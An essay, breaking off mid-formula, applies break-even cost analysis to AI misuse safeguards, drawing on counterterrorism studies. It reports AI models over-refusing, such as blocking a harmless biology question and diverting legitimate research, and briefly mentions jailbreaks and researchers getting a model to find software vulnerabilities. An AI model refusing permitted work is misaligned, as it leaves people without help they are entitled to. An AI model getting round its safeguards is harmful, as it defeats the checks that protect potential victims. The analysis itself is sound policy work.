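# Break-even cost-effectiveness analysis for AI misuse safeguards

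## What break-even analysis asks of an AI safeguard

Break-even analysis is a way of judging whether a protective measure is worth its cost when nobody can measure how much harm it prevents. The analyst starts from the cost, which is usually roughly known, and calculates how much benefit the measure would need to provide to justify it. US agencies have used the method for counterterrorism rules, because terrorist attacks are rare and a prevented attack often leaves no trace. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem with misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm.

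On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. People who asked about a lab result or a point from a biology course got their answer from a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, explains that Anthropic had expected to frustrate legitimate users and had accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. By then the company had narrowed the block, which reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests.

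It is hard to measure whether the wider block was worth having while it lasted. Anthropic can count the requests it diverted but not the weapons it prevented, because two months without a biological attack would look the same whether the block had stopped someone or there had been no one to stop.

### Four safeguards and who pays for them

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer pays for the training but has no separate system to run afterwards. Users lose out when the model declines a legitimate request, which is called a false refusal. When false refusals are frequent enough to make the system less useful, the pattern is called over-refusal. A partial refusal reduces the loss to users. In an example published by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a user asks for working attack code for a known software flaw. One acceptable response is to decline to provide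 the code and offer a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for detecting intrusions. A defender loses little from this response, but a professional who tests systems by attacking them loses most of what they asked for.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It runs alongside the main model, so the developer pays for extra computing on harmless conversations as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this "safety margin" and says that the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin reduces the risk to potential victims of an attack but disrupts more ordinary users' work. Diverting the request to a weaker model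 can reduce that disruption, but not always. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, relayed users' reports of sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic argues that without the broad classifier it would have held the whole model back for weeks or months, which would have been worse for users.

In an identity check, often called KYC after the "know your customer" rules in banking, the developer verifies who a customer is, and sometimes why they need access, before granting it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving away from restricting what its models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Applicants to its cybersecurity programme go through a government ID check and a KYC check, and since 1 September 2026 individual members have also needed a login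 key tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approved users can then switch on a mode with fewer refusals. The developer pays for the vetting, while users give up time and privacy. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, expects some users to leave over such checks. Others never qualify for access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "create high friction" for some legitimate researchers, but the programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

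Red-teaming means paying testers to try to defeat safeguards so that the developer can find and fix the weaknesses. Anthropic, for example, invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and is setting up a team to watch the submission channels day and night. The developer bears nearly all of the direct cost. The value of red-teaming depends on the repairs that follow, and a repair can inconvenience users. After researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

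### Expected loss and the value of a statistical life

To compare a safeguard's cost with harm that may never happen, analysts use an expected loss, which is the chance of an event in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a hypothetical attack has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year and would kill 100 people and destroy $580 million of property. To add the deaths to the property damage, analysts must first assign the deaths a dollar value.

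Regulators use the value of a statistical life, the amount of money they assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current US figure, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. The 2012 figure was $9.1 million.

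At $14.2 million each, the 100 deaths come to $1.42 billion. The total loss from the attack is $2 billion, and the expected loss is one two-hundredth of that, or $10 million a year. This is an average over many years, nearly all with no loss and about one in 200 with a loss of $2 billion.

Even within the US government, people disagree about how far to trust such sums. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by its rules on fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said the money figures conveyed more certainty than they deserved, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), and critics replied that it had priced human life at zero. The dispute matters less for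 break-even analysis than for most methods, because a reader can easily redo the sum with a different value. Counting deaths alone, a safeguard that costs $2 million a year breaks even if it prevents one death about every seven years at the official value of a life, or one about every fourteen years at twice that value.

### Three methods of appraisal

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking for the White House, issues guidance, called Circular A-4, on how agencies should weigh costs and benefits. The National Academies' *Methods and Limitations of Regulatory Assessment* (2018), an appendix to a study of bomb-making chemicals, arranges the circular's methods in a hierarchy, with each step down requiring less knowledge of the benefits.

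Benefit-cost analysis is at the top. It puts a money value on all costs and benefits and calculates the difference. Suppose a classifier costs $2 million a year and is certain to remove 30% of the risk from the invented attack. It would save $3 million a year in expected losses, so society would be $1 million a year better off.

Cost-effectiveness analysis measures the benefit in its natural units when analysts can count it but cannot assign it a dollar value. The same classifier prevents 0.15 expected deaths a year, so each costs about $13 million to prevent, excluding property damage. This figure is useful for choosing between two classifiers, but the method does not determine whether $13 million is a good price.

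Both sums depend on the 30% figure, which AI developers lack. Break-even analysis, which OMB also calls threshold analysis, is meant for this situation. When important benefits are hard to measure, agencies following the circular calculate how small the value of those benefits could be "before the rule would yield zero net benefits". In the example, the classifier costs $2 million and the expected loss is $10 million, so the classifier breaks even if it removes 20% of that loss. An analyst can also hold the effect fixed and solve for another unknown, such as how often attacks would have to occur for the safeguard to break even, as the Department of Homeland Security has done.

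The result is a condition the safeguard must meet, and showing that it does takes other evidence. How useful the analysis is therefore depends on the threshold. If a safeguard needed to remove only a thousandth of the risk, few people would hesitate to adopt it. If it needed to remove three times the risk that exists, it could not justify its cost. With a threshold of 20%, people could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguard meets it.

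OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke that revision and reinstate the September 2003 version. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms the return to the 2003 text, which the National Academies quoted for the threshold question.

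Many of the revision's changes, such as lower discount rates (the rates at which analysts mark down future benefits), matter little for a safeguard whose costs and benefits fall in the same year. The change in how agencies count effects abroad matters more. Cordes notes that the 2003 circular has agencies focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately, while the 2023 draft gave them more room to count global effects. A pandemic that began with help from an American model would spread to other countries, so an agency that follows the 2003 circular will start from a smaller expected loss than an analyst who counts everyone, and will require a larger risk reduction from the same safeguard.

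The circular guides federal agencies. AI companies have chosen most of their safeguards themselves, so the circular offers them a method but does not require them to use it. Even in government, cost-benefit analysis is only one of several inputs to a decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some contain no figures for benefits.

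### Whose costs and whose benefits

A developer, a customer and a government can correctly reach different answers about the same safeguard because each counts different costs and benefits.

The developer counts salaries, computing and lost sales as costs. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, delaying their previous work. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. The developer can count as benefits the lawsuits, bad publicity and government action that it avoids, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. In the invented example, a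 $2 million classifier breaks even for society if it removes a fifth of the risk. A company that expected to bear 5% of the loss would have an expected loss of only $500,000 a year, so the classifier would lose it money even if it worked perfectly.

The reverse can also happen, and may have in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' technique and placed export controls on the model, which barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The company reported that, in its own tests, older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the new classifier removed very little risk while subjecting programmers to false refusals. It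 could still have been worthwhile for Anthropic, because the alternative was a product that nobody could use. However, the company had an obvious interest in playing the technique down, and the government evidently took it more seriously.

Customers choose a model based on their own time and money. Each customer's share of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe is tiny and the same whichever model they use, so a blocked customer has good reason to go elsewhere. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by a working researcher, shows how easy that can be. The test question was about a method for breaking open human cells in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds. Several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered it, and a molecular biologist graded two of those answers at 85%, against 75% for the older Claude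 Opus 5. One of the two cost five cents, and the refusal cost about half as much. Because this was one harmless question graded by one person, it is not evidence that dangerous help is equally easy to find. It does illustrate how a safeguard's harms and benefits are linked. A good substitute reduces the harm a false refusal does to an honest user, and if it is equally good for an attacker, it also reduces the benefit of a correct refusal.

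A government acting for society as a whole should count these losses, whoever bears them, but leave out transfers. When a customer moves from Anthropic to a competitor, the competitor gains the revenue Anthropic loses, so the social cost is only the trouble of switching and any difference in quality. Society also bears costs that appear in no company's accounts, such as the harm to patients if a safeguard delays a treatment. In August 2026, Fable 5 still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

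### The quantities to estimate

The calculation uses three quantities, and the first is the yearly cost. The National Academies consider costs easier to assess than benefits, except for costs that depend on how businesses and consumers behave. This exception is large for AI safeguards. A developer can look up its spending on staff and computing, but the cost of false refusals depends on how many there are, what the users wanted and how well the fallback served them. It is also debatable whether a delayed treatment is a cost or a reduction in benefits. Robinson prefers to use "costs" only for the inputs needed to run a measure and to subtract harmful side effects from its benefits. The break-even point is the same either way, as long as the analyst counts each effect once.

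The next quantity is the baseline loss, L, which is the expected yearly loss from AI-assisted attacks without the safeguard. The other safeguards stay in place in this comparison, so L is smaller for a classifier added to a model that already refuses most dangerous requests than for the same classifier on a model with no other protection. Data are scarce for the reasons the National Academies give for terrorism in general: attacks are infrequent and vary enormously, and much of the information about them is sensitive.

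The last quantity is the risk reduction, R, the fraction of the baseline loss that the safeguard removes, from 0 to 1. Dividing the yearly cost by L gives the critical risk reduction, the R at which benefits equal costs. The actual R is hard to know because attackers adapt. In the National Academies' example, a terrorist who cannot buy the chemicals for a bomb may use a vehicle or a knife instead, or may strike somewhere else. This is called displacement, and a blocked user of an AI system may only need to open another model. A safeguard can therefore have a high blocking rate in a test and still have a low R. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but if other models would have given an attacker the same help, the R for that technique was close to zero.

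## Past applications: break-even studies of counterterrorism measures

In the mid-2000s, Americans could drive home from Canada or Mexico without a passport. Congress had ordered a more reliable way of checking identity and citizenship, and the border agency proposed requiring citizens to carry a passport, a passport card or a trusted-traveller card. The agency could estimate the cost of the documents but did not know how many attacks they would prevent. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) defined and calculated the rule's critical risk reduction, which is how much of the country's terrorism risk it would have to remove to break even.

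### Deriving the critical risk reduction

The derivation starts from the ordinary test that a measure should save more than it costs. Let L be the baseline loss, L₁ the expected yearly loss once the measure is in place, and C the extra yearly cost. The measure passes if

L − L₁ > C

LaTourrette and Willis then express the saving as a fraction of the baseline loss. This fraction is the risk reduction, R:

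R = (L − L₁) / L

It follows that L − L₁ equals R × L. Putting this into the test gives R × L > C, and dividing both sides by L gives

R > C / L

The critical risk reduction is C / L, the value of R at which the two sides are equal. Because R compares total losses, it covers both measures that make attacks rarer and measures that make them less damaging. If attackers switch to another target, the losses there count toward L₁, so displacement lowers R.

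Four cases need separate treatment. If the cost exceeds the baseline loss, C / L is greater than 1 and the measure cannot pay for itself however well it works. If the measure costs nothing, it is worthwhile as long as there is some risk for it to reduce. If it saves money overall, C is negative and the measure is always worthwhile. If the baseline loss is zero, C / L is undefined and only a measure that saves money is worth adopting. The first case is the most useful in practice because an analyst can reject the measure without knowing anything about R.

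### The border-document rule

The border agency's preferred version of the rule cost $360 million a year. This included the documents, the technology to read them and the value to travellers of the trips they would stop making. Those lost trips resemble false refusals by an AI model, since nearly everyone who gave one up would have been harmless.

LaTourrette and Willis took the baseline loss from a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. (The company also sponsored the research centre that produced the study.) Twice a year, experts judged how likely terrorists were to attack and which cities, targets and weapons they would choose. The model combined these judgments with engineering estimates of the damage from 37 kinds of attack on more than 3,000 targets. Its standard estimate of average yearly losses in the United States was 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries and $1.3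 billion in property damage and lost business.

At $3 million per death, the deaths add $1.35 billion and the injuries roughly $100 million, bringing the baseline loss to about $2.7 billion. Using $6 million per death and higher values for serious injuries raises the baseline loss to $5.2 billion. Dividing $360 million by these figures gives critical risk reductions of 13% and 7%, respectively.

The risk reduction needed to break even is inversely proportional to L. If the true loss is half the estimate, the rule has to remove 14 to 26% of the risk, and if it is double, 3.5 to 6.6%. With the halved risk, and with casualties valued only at their medical costs and lost output, the required reduction rose to 35%. Uncertainty about the cost of the rule mattered less, because the estimates varied by only about a factor of two, from about $270 million to $520 million a year.

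LaTourrette and Willis thought the model probably understated losses because it left out what commercial insurers do not cover, such as government buildings, shoppers and passengers. But an average of 450 deaths a year equals one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 (9/11) every six or seven years, which looks high in hindsight.

Even a 7% reduction in all terrorism risk is a lot to expect from a document requirement at land crossings. If a fifth of the expected loss came from attackers who would otherwise enter that way, the rule would have to remove between a third and two-thirds of that part of the risk. Attackers could still try to use a forged card or cross an unguarded stretch of border.

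### Counting attacks instead

A percentage of national risk is hard to picture. The same equation can be solved for the number of attacks, given an assumed risk reduction:

attacks per year = C / (loss per attack × R)

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, used this version to judge the growth in US spending on homeland security after 9/11. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, a civil engineer, are both critics of that spending. They put the increase at $75 billion a year and assumed that it removed 45% of the risk. They used a loss of $100 million per attack, which they considered a high estimate for a small attack such as the car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010. On these figures, the spending would break even at 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

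Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, repeated the calculation for a range of attacks and risk reductions. The table gives some of their results, showing how many attacks would have to occur each year without any counterterrorism measures for $75 billion a year in spending to break even.

| Attack of this size | Loss per attack | If spending removes 10% of the risk | 50% | 90% |
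|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 7,500 | 1,500 | 833 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 1,500 | 300 | 167 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 150 | 30 | 17 |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

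Mueller and Stewart concentrated on the 50% column. For the new spending to break even, there would have to be 300 Boston-size attacks a year, of which it would avert 150. Older security measures and a more alert public would have to stop nearly all the others. For attacks on the scale of 9/11, the break-even rate is three every four years. They considered these rates implausibly high and concluded that the increase in spending had not been justified.

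The 50% is an assumption, which Mueller and Stewart defend as generous because agencies usually adopt the most cost-effective measures first. They cite a 2006 study of shopping centres, led by Tom LaTourrette, in which reporting suspicious packages reduced risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances cost far more and reduced it by only 15%. Mueller and Stewart's cost figure is also on the low side, because it leaves out about $50 billion a year in losses such as time spent in airport queues. In the 2011 paper they also cite an estimate that airport security causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because some people drive instead of flying.

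The same method gave a much more favourable result for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If its work removes 90% of the risk, it breaks even by averting six Boston-size attacks a year, or by removing 90% of the damage from one 9/11 every 60 years. If it removes only 50%, the required number of attacks nearly doubles. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find one 9/11 in 60 years plausible enough to justify the budget, and that others will see 9/11 as an aberration.

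### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Break-even analysis is more informative when it compares several defences against the same attack. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) studied ways to stop hijackers from crashing an airliner into a building. They assumed that such an attack would cause a loss of $50 billion.

They started with the security that would remain without the measures they were testing. Hijackers face eleven layers of security before boarding, and Stewart and Mueller gave each a 10% chance of stopping them. On the aircraft, they gave the passengers a 5% chance, the crew 10%, any police officer who happened to be aboard 1%, and the hardened cockpit door 75%. If these chances are independent, the probability that hijackers get past everything is

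0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 0.07

Existing security stops about 93% of hijacking attempts. An air marshal would stop almost any hijacking on the same flight, but Stewart and Mueller assumed that marshals would be on only 10% of the flights that hijackers chose. Marshals would therefore stop a tenth of the remaining 7%, or about 0.7% of all attempts, which Stewart and Mueller rounded up to 1%. Marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would break even if there were 2.4 attempts a year.

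Cheaper measures break even with far fewer attempts. A secondary barrier is a lightweight gate that blocks the way to the cockpit while the door is open. Fitting one to every US airliner would cost $13.5 million a year and raise the share of attempts stopped by five percentage points, so the barriers would break even at one attempt every 200 years. Training volunteer pilots to carry guns costs $22 million a year and breaks even at one attempt every 50 years.

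Stewart and Mueller had found in earlier work that hardened cockpit doors were very cost-effective. They did not calculate a break-even point for the doors in 2013, but their assumptions are enough to work one out. They assumed that the doors cut the share of attempts that succeed from about 27% to 7%, and that they cost airlines up to $500 million over ten years. At $50 million a year, the doors would break even if there were about one attempt every 200 years.

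These figures include every attempt that would succeed without any security. If an analyst counts only the hijackings that would get past all the other layers, marshals stop 10% of them and break even if about one occurs every four years. The benefit is the same, but the break-even rate sounds far less absurd. The same choice arises with AI safeguards. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and a classifier catches half of the rest, the classifier stops 1% of all harmful requests, or 50% of those the model would have answered. Either percentage is correct if the baseline loss covers the same set of requests.

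The best evidence against the marshals comes from comparing packages of security measures. If airlines installed the barriers and the number of armed pilots doubled, keeping all the marshals instead of a quarter of them would cost another $900 million a year and raise the share of hijackings stopped by 0.1 percentage points. There would have to be 18 hijacking attempts a year for that extra spending to break even.

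All the percentages in the study are judgments, and Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that the layers may not be independent. A hijacker skilled enough to beat one check may also be better than average at beating the next, in which case the multiplication overstates the layers' combined protection. The conclusion about marshals is fairly robust, however. Even if both the marshals' effect and the loss from an attack were doubled, the break-even point would still be more than one attempt every two years.

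### A rule aimed at one kind of bomb

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed registering buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers can turn into an explosive, and checking them against a terrorist watch list. This resembles an identity check on AI users, since nearly all the customers are legitimate and the seller cannot tell from an order what the buyer intends.

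The department measured the programme against the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate killed 168 people. At the current official value of $14.2 million per death, the deaths alone amount to a loss of $2.4 billion. To break even, such a programme would have to prevent one attack of this size every 24 years for each $100 million it costs a year. At the $3 million per death that LaTourrette and Willis used for their lower estimate, the interval falls to five years. Counting injuries, property damage and disruption would lengthen the interval.

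Using a single reference attack makes sense because the programme concerns a single material, but one bombing provides little evidence for estimating how often such attacks would happen.

### What a threshold leaves open

LaTourrette and Willis acknowledge that a break-even analysis establishes only what a measure must achieve. In November 2011 RAND, the US research organisation where they worked, held a workshop with the consultancy Industrial Economics on whether the border agency could improve on this method. Jennifer Baxter of Industrial Economics, who had initiated the border study, told the workshop that break-even analysis cannot show whether a rule is economically efficient or distinguish between alternatives that cost about the same. She thought it was most useful for identifying extreme cases, in which the cost is so large compared with what is at risk that a net benefit is unlikely.

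Baxter also explained why the agency settled for break-even analysis, which it adopted in 2005 after trying to estimate risk reductions directly. The historical record was too short, new models took longer to build than the rule-making schedule allowed, and each alternative rule needed another round of expert judgments. Some inputs were classified, so the agency could not publish them. There was also little interest in the work, because people generally felt that any rule that might prevent another 9/11 was worth its cost.

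The workshop participants recommended keeping break-even analysis and making it more descriptive, with a plausible account of how each rule would lead to fewer or smaller attacks. James Hammitt, an economist at Harvard, pointed out that a full benefit-cost analysis uses the same information but arranges it differently. It applies a probability distribution to the attack, whereas a break-even analysis solves for the probability, which readers then compare with their own beliefs.

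Some participants wanted to help readers with that comparison by asking experts how likely the true value was to lie above or below the break-even point. If experts put the chance of an attack at 5% a year and the measure breaks even at 1%, a decision-maker can see that the experts' estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the measure not to be worth its cost. Others warned that experts cannot supply knowledge they do not have. Two analysts from the Department of Homeland Security, Tony Cheesebrough and Ryan Wise, pointed out that the staff who run a programme know the most about how well it works but also have an interest in the answer. The same is true of an AI company that estimates the effect of its own safeguards.

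A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the department's risk analysis in 2010. Mueller and Stewart report that the committee praised the methods for natural disasters, which drew on extensive data, but found none for terrorism that were adequate to support decisions. Their 2011 paper also quotes the committee's criticism of a pattern of trusting highly uncertain numbers. Break-even analysis avoids part of this criticism because it does not require an estimate of R, but if an analyst takes L from a model of terrorism risk, the model's errors still affect the result. For example, the border rule's threshold of 7 to 13% is only as reliable as the estimate of 450 deaths a year.

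### The choice of attack

An analyst can make almost any measure look worthwhile by comparing it with a large enough attack. LaTourrette and Willis demonstrated this by comparing the border rule, which they took to cost $425 million a year, with a nuclear explosion in an American city. The insurers' model contained 740 versions of this attack, with losses from $2 billion to $625 billion. The rule breaks even if it prevents one explosion every hundred years at the average loss of $42 billion, one every 1,400 years at the largest loss, or one about every five years at the smallest.

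Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of focusing on the worst case and neglecting its probability. They also describe a scoring system, examined by the Congressional Research Service, in which the Department of Homeland Security added points for an attack's likelihood to points for its consequences. Because the department added the scores instead of multiplying them, a target that nobody would ever attack could still qualify for protection.

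Their own results also depend on the choice of attack. In 2011 they assumed that an attack like the one attempted in Times Square would cause $100 million in losses. In 2014 they raised that to about $500 million, after the Boston bombing had shown how much a manhunt and closed businesses could cost a city. Under the earlier assumption of a 45% risk reduction, that change alone lowers the break-even point from 1,667 attacks a year to 333. Both numbers are implausibly high, so their conclusion holds, but a fivefold change could reverse the conclusion for a measure closer to breaking even.

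LaTourrette and Willis recommend using the total risk from all attacks for measures with broad effects, and single scenarios for measures directed at one weapon or type of target. Baxter also found the total-risk approach more appealing, but noted that its models are expensive and often contain secret or proprietary information. A table of several attacks, like that of Mueller and Stewart, costs less and is easier to check. Readers can choose the row they find most credible, though they still need some idea of how likely each attack is.

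Some workshop participants suggested choosing measures that work reasonably well across many scenarios, which would avoid the need for probabilities. Another objected that this only hides the need for them, since whoever selects the scenarios assumes they are the likely ones.

### Attackers who change their plans

Hammitt told the RAND workshop that protecting a target or a route into the country prevents some attacks and diverts others. A terrorist who expects trouble at an official border crossing may enter somewhere else.

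Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are less adaptable than this argument assumes. They cite Michael Kenney, a political scientist who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and studied court records from Britain and Spain. He found that Islamist militants there were short of know-how, prone to mistakes and limited in their ability to learn. Stewart and Mueller add that many terrorists' choices of target look nearly random to the defender.

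This evidence supports treating the threat as a probability, but displacement remains a problem because even a poor planner can move to a nearby building. Mueller and Stewart themselves write in their 2014 article that a dedicated terrorist would have little difficulty finding another target. They note that attackers who targeted military sites in the United States typically chose recruiting offices in cities, which are much less secure than bases.

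LaTourrette and Willis's definition of R allows for displacement, but tests of a barrier or a checkpoint measure only what happens there.

### Attacks that never happened

Defenders of security spending argue that its main successes are invisible. Some would-be attackers give up without telling anyone, and the authorities may keep foiled plots secret. A low number of attacks could therefore mean that the spending is working.

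Mueller and Stewart counted 54 publicly known cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States in the twelve years after 9/11. The attackers killed 19 people. At $6 million per death, the losses average less than $10 million a year. Even if the border rule had prevented all of these deaths, that benefit alone would not have covered its $360 million cost.

They give several reasons to doubt that the hidden cases would change the picture. Police forces tend to publicise the plots they stop. Dana Priest, a journalist at the *Washington Post*, asked officials who claimed secret successes to describe them even in general terms, and none did. The authorities also convicted some suspected terrorists of minor offences such as immigration violations, and none of those later released appears among the 54 cases. If security measures had been deterring large numbers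 of attackers, more plots should also have appeared in the months just after 9/11, before most of the new measures were in place.

These arguments are strong against the claim that the spending prevented 150 Boston-size attacks a year, because that many attackers would have left traces in arrests, confessions or failed attempts. The arguments are much weaker for rare disasters. If an attack like 9/11 happened on average once every 60 years without any counterterrorism, about 80% of twelve-year periods would have none. Twelve years without one are therefore little evidence of whether the FBI meets its break-even condition. The count also starts just after the deadliest terrorist attack in history, so it underestimates the long-run average.

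Insurance prices can also be used to estimate the risk. Mueller and Stewart report that in 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. They infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a property below one in 30,000 a year. One reason to take this estimate seriously is that insurers have money at stake. However, the US government had agreed to share large terrorism losses with them, so the premium may not have covered the whole expected loss.

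### The weight of a death from terrorism

LaTourrette and Willis suggest that a value of a statistical life derived from ordinary risks, such as accidents at work, may be too low for terrorism, which people feel less able to control and which can kill thousands at once. In a 2010 study for the Department of Homeland Security, Lisa Robinson, James Hammitt and colleagues suggested valuing deaths from terrorism at twice the usual amount.

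Mueller and Stewart prefer to use the ordinary value of a statistical life and add the economic, social and psychological effects of each attack separately, which reduces the risk of counting the same harm twice. For example, people may pay more to avoid terrorism partly because it disrupts city life. An analyst who doubles the value of each life saved and also adds lost tourism would then count some of that disruption twice. Mueller and Stewart also argue that extra counterterrorism spending can lead to more deaths, because the same money might save more people elsewhere.

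Participants in the RAND workshop were unsure whether research supported a higher value per death, and they doubted that it would change the analysis much. It makes little difference for the largest attacks in Mueller and Stewart's table. Deaths account for only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from 9/11, so doubling their value lowers the break-even frequency for the $75 billion from 0.75 attacks a year to 0.68. The effect is greater when deaths make up most of the loss. For a shooting like the one at Fort Hood, where 13 people died and wider economic damage was small, doubling the value would lower the break-even frequency from 1,500 attacks a year to about 800.

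## Models: the break-even condition for an AI safeguard

LaTourrette and Willis's critical risk reduction, C / L, applies unchanged to an AI safeguard. An analyst who splits C and R into smaller parts can use separate evidence for each.

### The yearly cost

The yearly cost of a safeguard is

C = F + (N × c) + (M × f × v) + K

F is the fixed cost, such as staff, training and red-teaming. N is the number of requests a year and c the computing cost of checking one. M is the number of legitimate requests, f the false refusal rate, and v the average loss to a user when the model refuses a legitimate request. K is the burden of identity checks.

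A hypothetical classifier screens requests to a model that receives 10 billion a year, nearly all of them legitimate. The fixed cost is $5 million. Checking each request costs a twentieth of a cent, which adds $5 million. The classifier blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests, or 5 million a year, and each block costs the user $2 in lost time and worse answers, for a total of $10 million. There are no identity checks, so K is zero. The classifier therefore costs $20 million a year, half of which falls on users and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

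The annual fixed cost, F, depends on how long the safeguard lasts. If a developer spends $3 million on a classifier and has to replace it after six months, F is $6 million.

The value v is easy to get wrong because classifiers do not block requests at random. A biology classifier, for example, mostly blocks biologists. If the average request to the model is worth 10 cents but the average blocked request is worth $2, using the first figure understates the harm to users by a factor of 20. The formula also treats every false refusal as equally harmful. Five million refusals spread over 100 million people are a minor nuisance, but if they all fell on 50,000 researchers, they would average 100 each, and many of those researchers would stop using the model.

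For identity checks, K includes the cost of vetting, the applicants' time and the losses of people who give up or fail to qualify. Suppose 100,000 people apply, vetting costs $5 each, and the form takes each applicant 20 minutes, valued at $30 an hour. That comes to $1.5 million. If another 2,000 people go without access they would each have valued at $500, K rises to $2.5 million.

### The risk reduction

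The risk reduction is a product of three terms:

R = g × b × (1 − d)

Here g is the share of the baseline loss that passes through the guarded model, b is the share of attempts through that model that the safeguard stops, and d is displacement, the share of stopped attempts that succeed by another route.

Suppose the baseline loss is $200 million a year and half of it passes through the guarded model, so g is 0.5. The safeguard can affect $100 million of the loss. If it stops 80% of the attempts that cause this $100 million loss, it blocks $80 million. If half of the blocked attackers then succeed with another model or method, $40 million of the loss returns. The safeguard prevents the other $40 million, so R is 0.2.

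| Change | g | b | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The safeguard stops every attempt | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blocked attackers find fewer alternatives | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Most competing developers adopt the same safeguard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

A developer can test and improve b, but even a perfect safeguard raises R only from 0.20 to 0.25 in this example. Larger gains come from g and d, which depend mostly on what other developers do. In the last row, g covers all the models that have the safeguard, so the cost must also include all of them.

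Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong estimate of R if the most dangerous attackers are also the hardest to stop. Suppose 90% of attackers are novices who account for only 20% of the loss. The safeguard stops 95% of them, and 30% of those succeed elsewhere. The other attackers are experts. The safeguard stops 30% of them, and 90% of those succeed elsewhere. With g at 0.5 for both groups, R is about 0.08. An analyst who averaged b and d over the number of attackers would get 0.28, more than three times the correct value. Both terms therefore have to be weighted by the loss each group would cause, but most tests of safeguards only count attempts.

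### Solving for each unknown

An analyst can rearrange the break-even condition, R × L = C, to solve for whichever quantity is hardest to estimate.

Suppose the $200 million baseline loss comes from a $2 billion attack that would happen once every ten years. The critical risk reduction is $20 million / $200 million, or 0.1. With R at 0.2, the classifier saves twice what it costs.

Mueller and Stewart's formula gives a critical attack frequency of $20 million / ($2 billion × 0.2), or 0.05 a year. The classifier breaks even if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 20 years.

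The highest tolerable false refusal rate is

f = (R × L − F − N × c − K) / (M × v)

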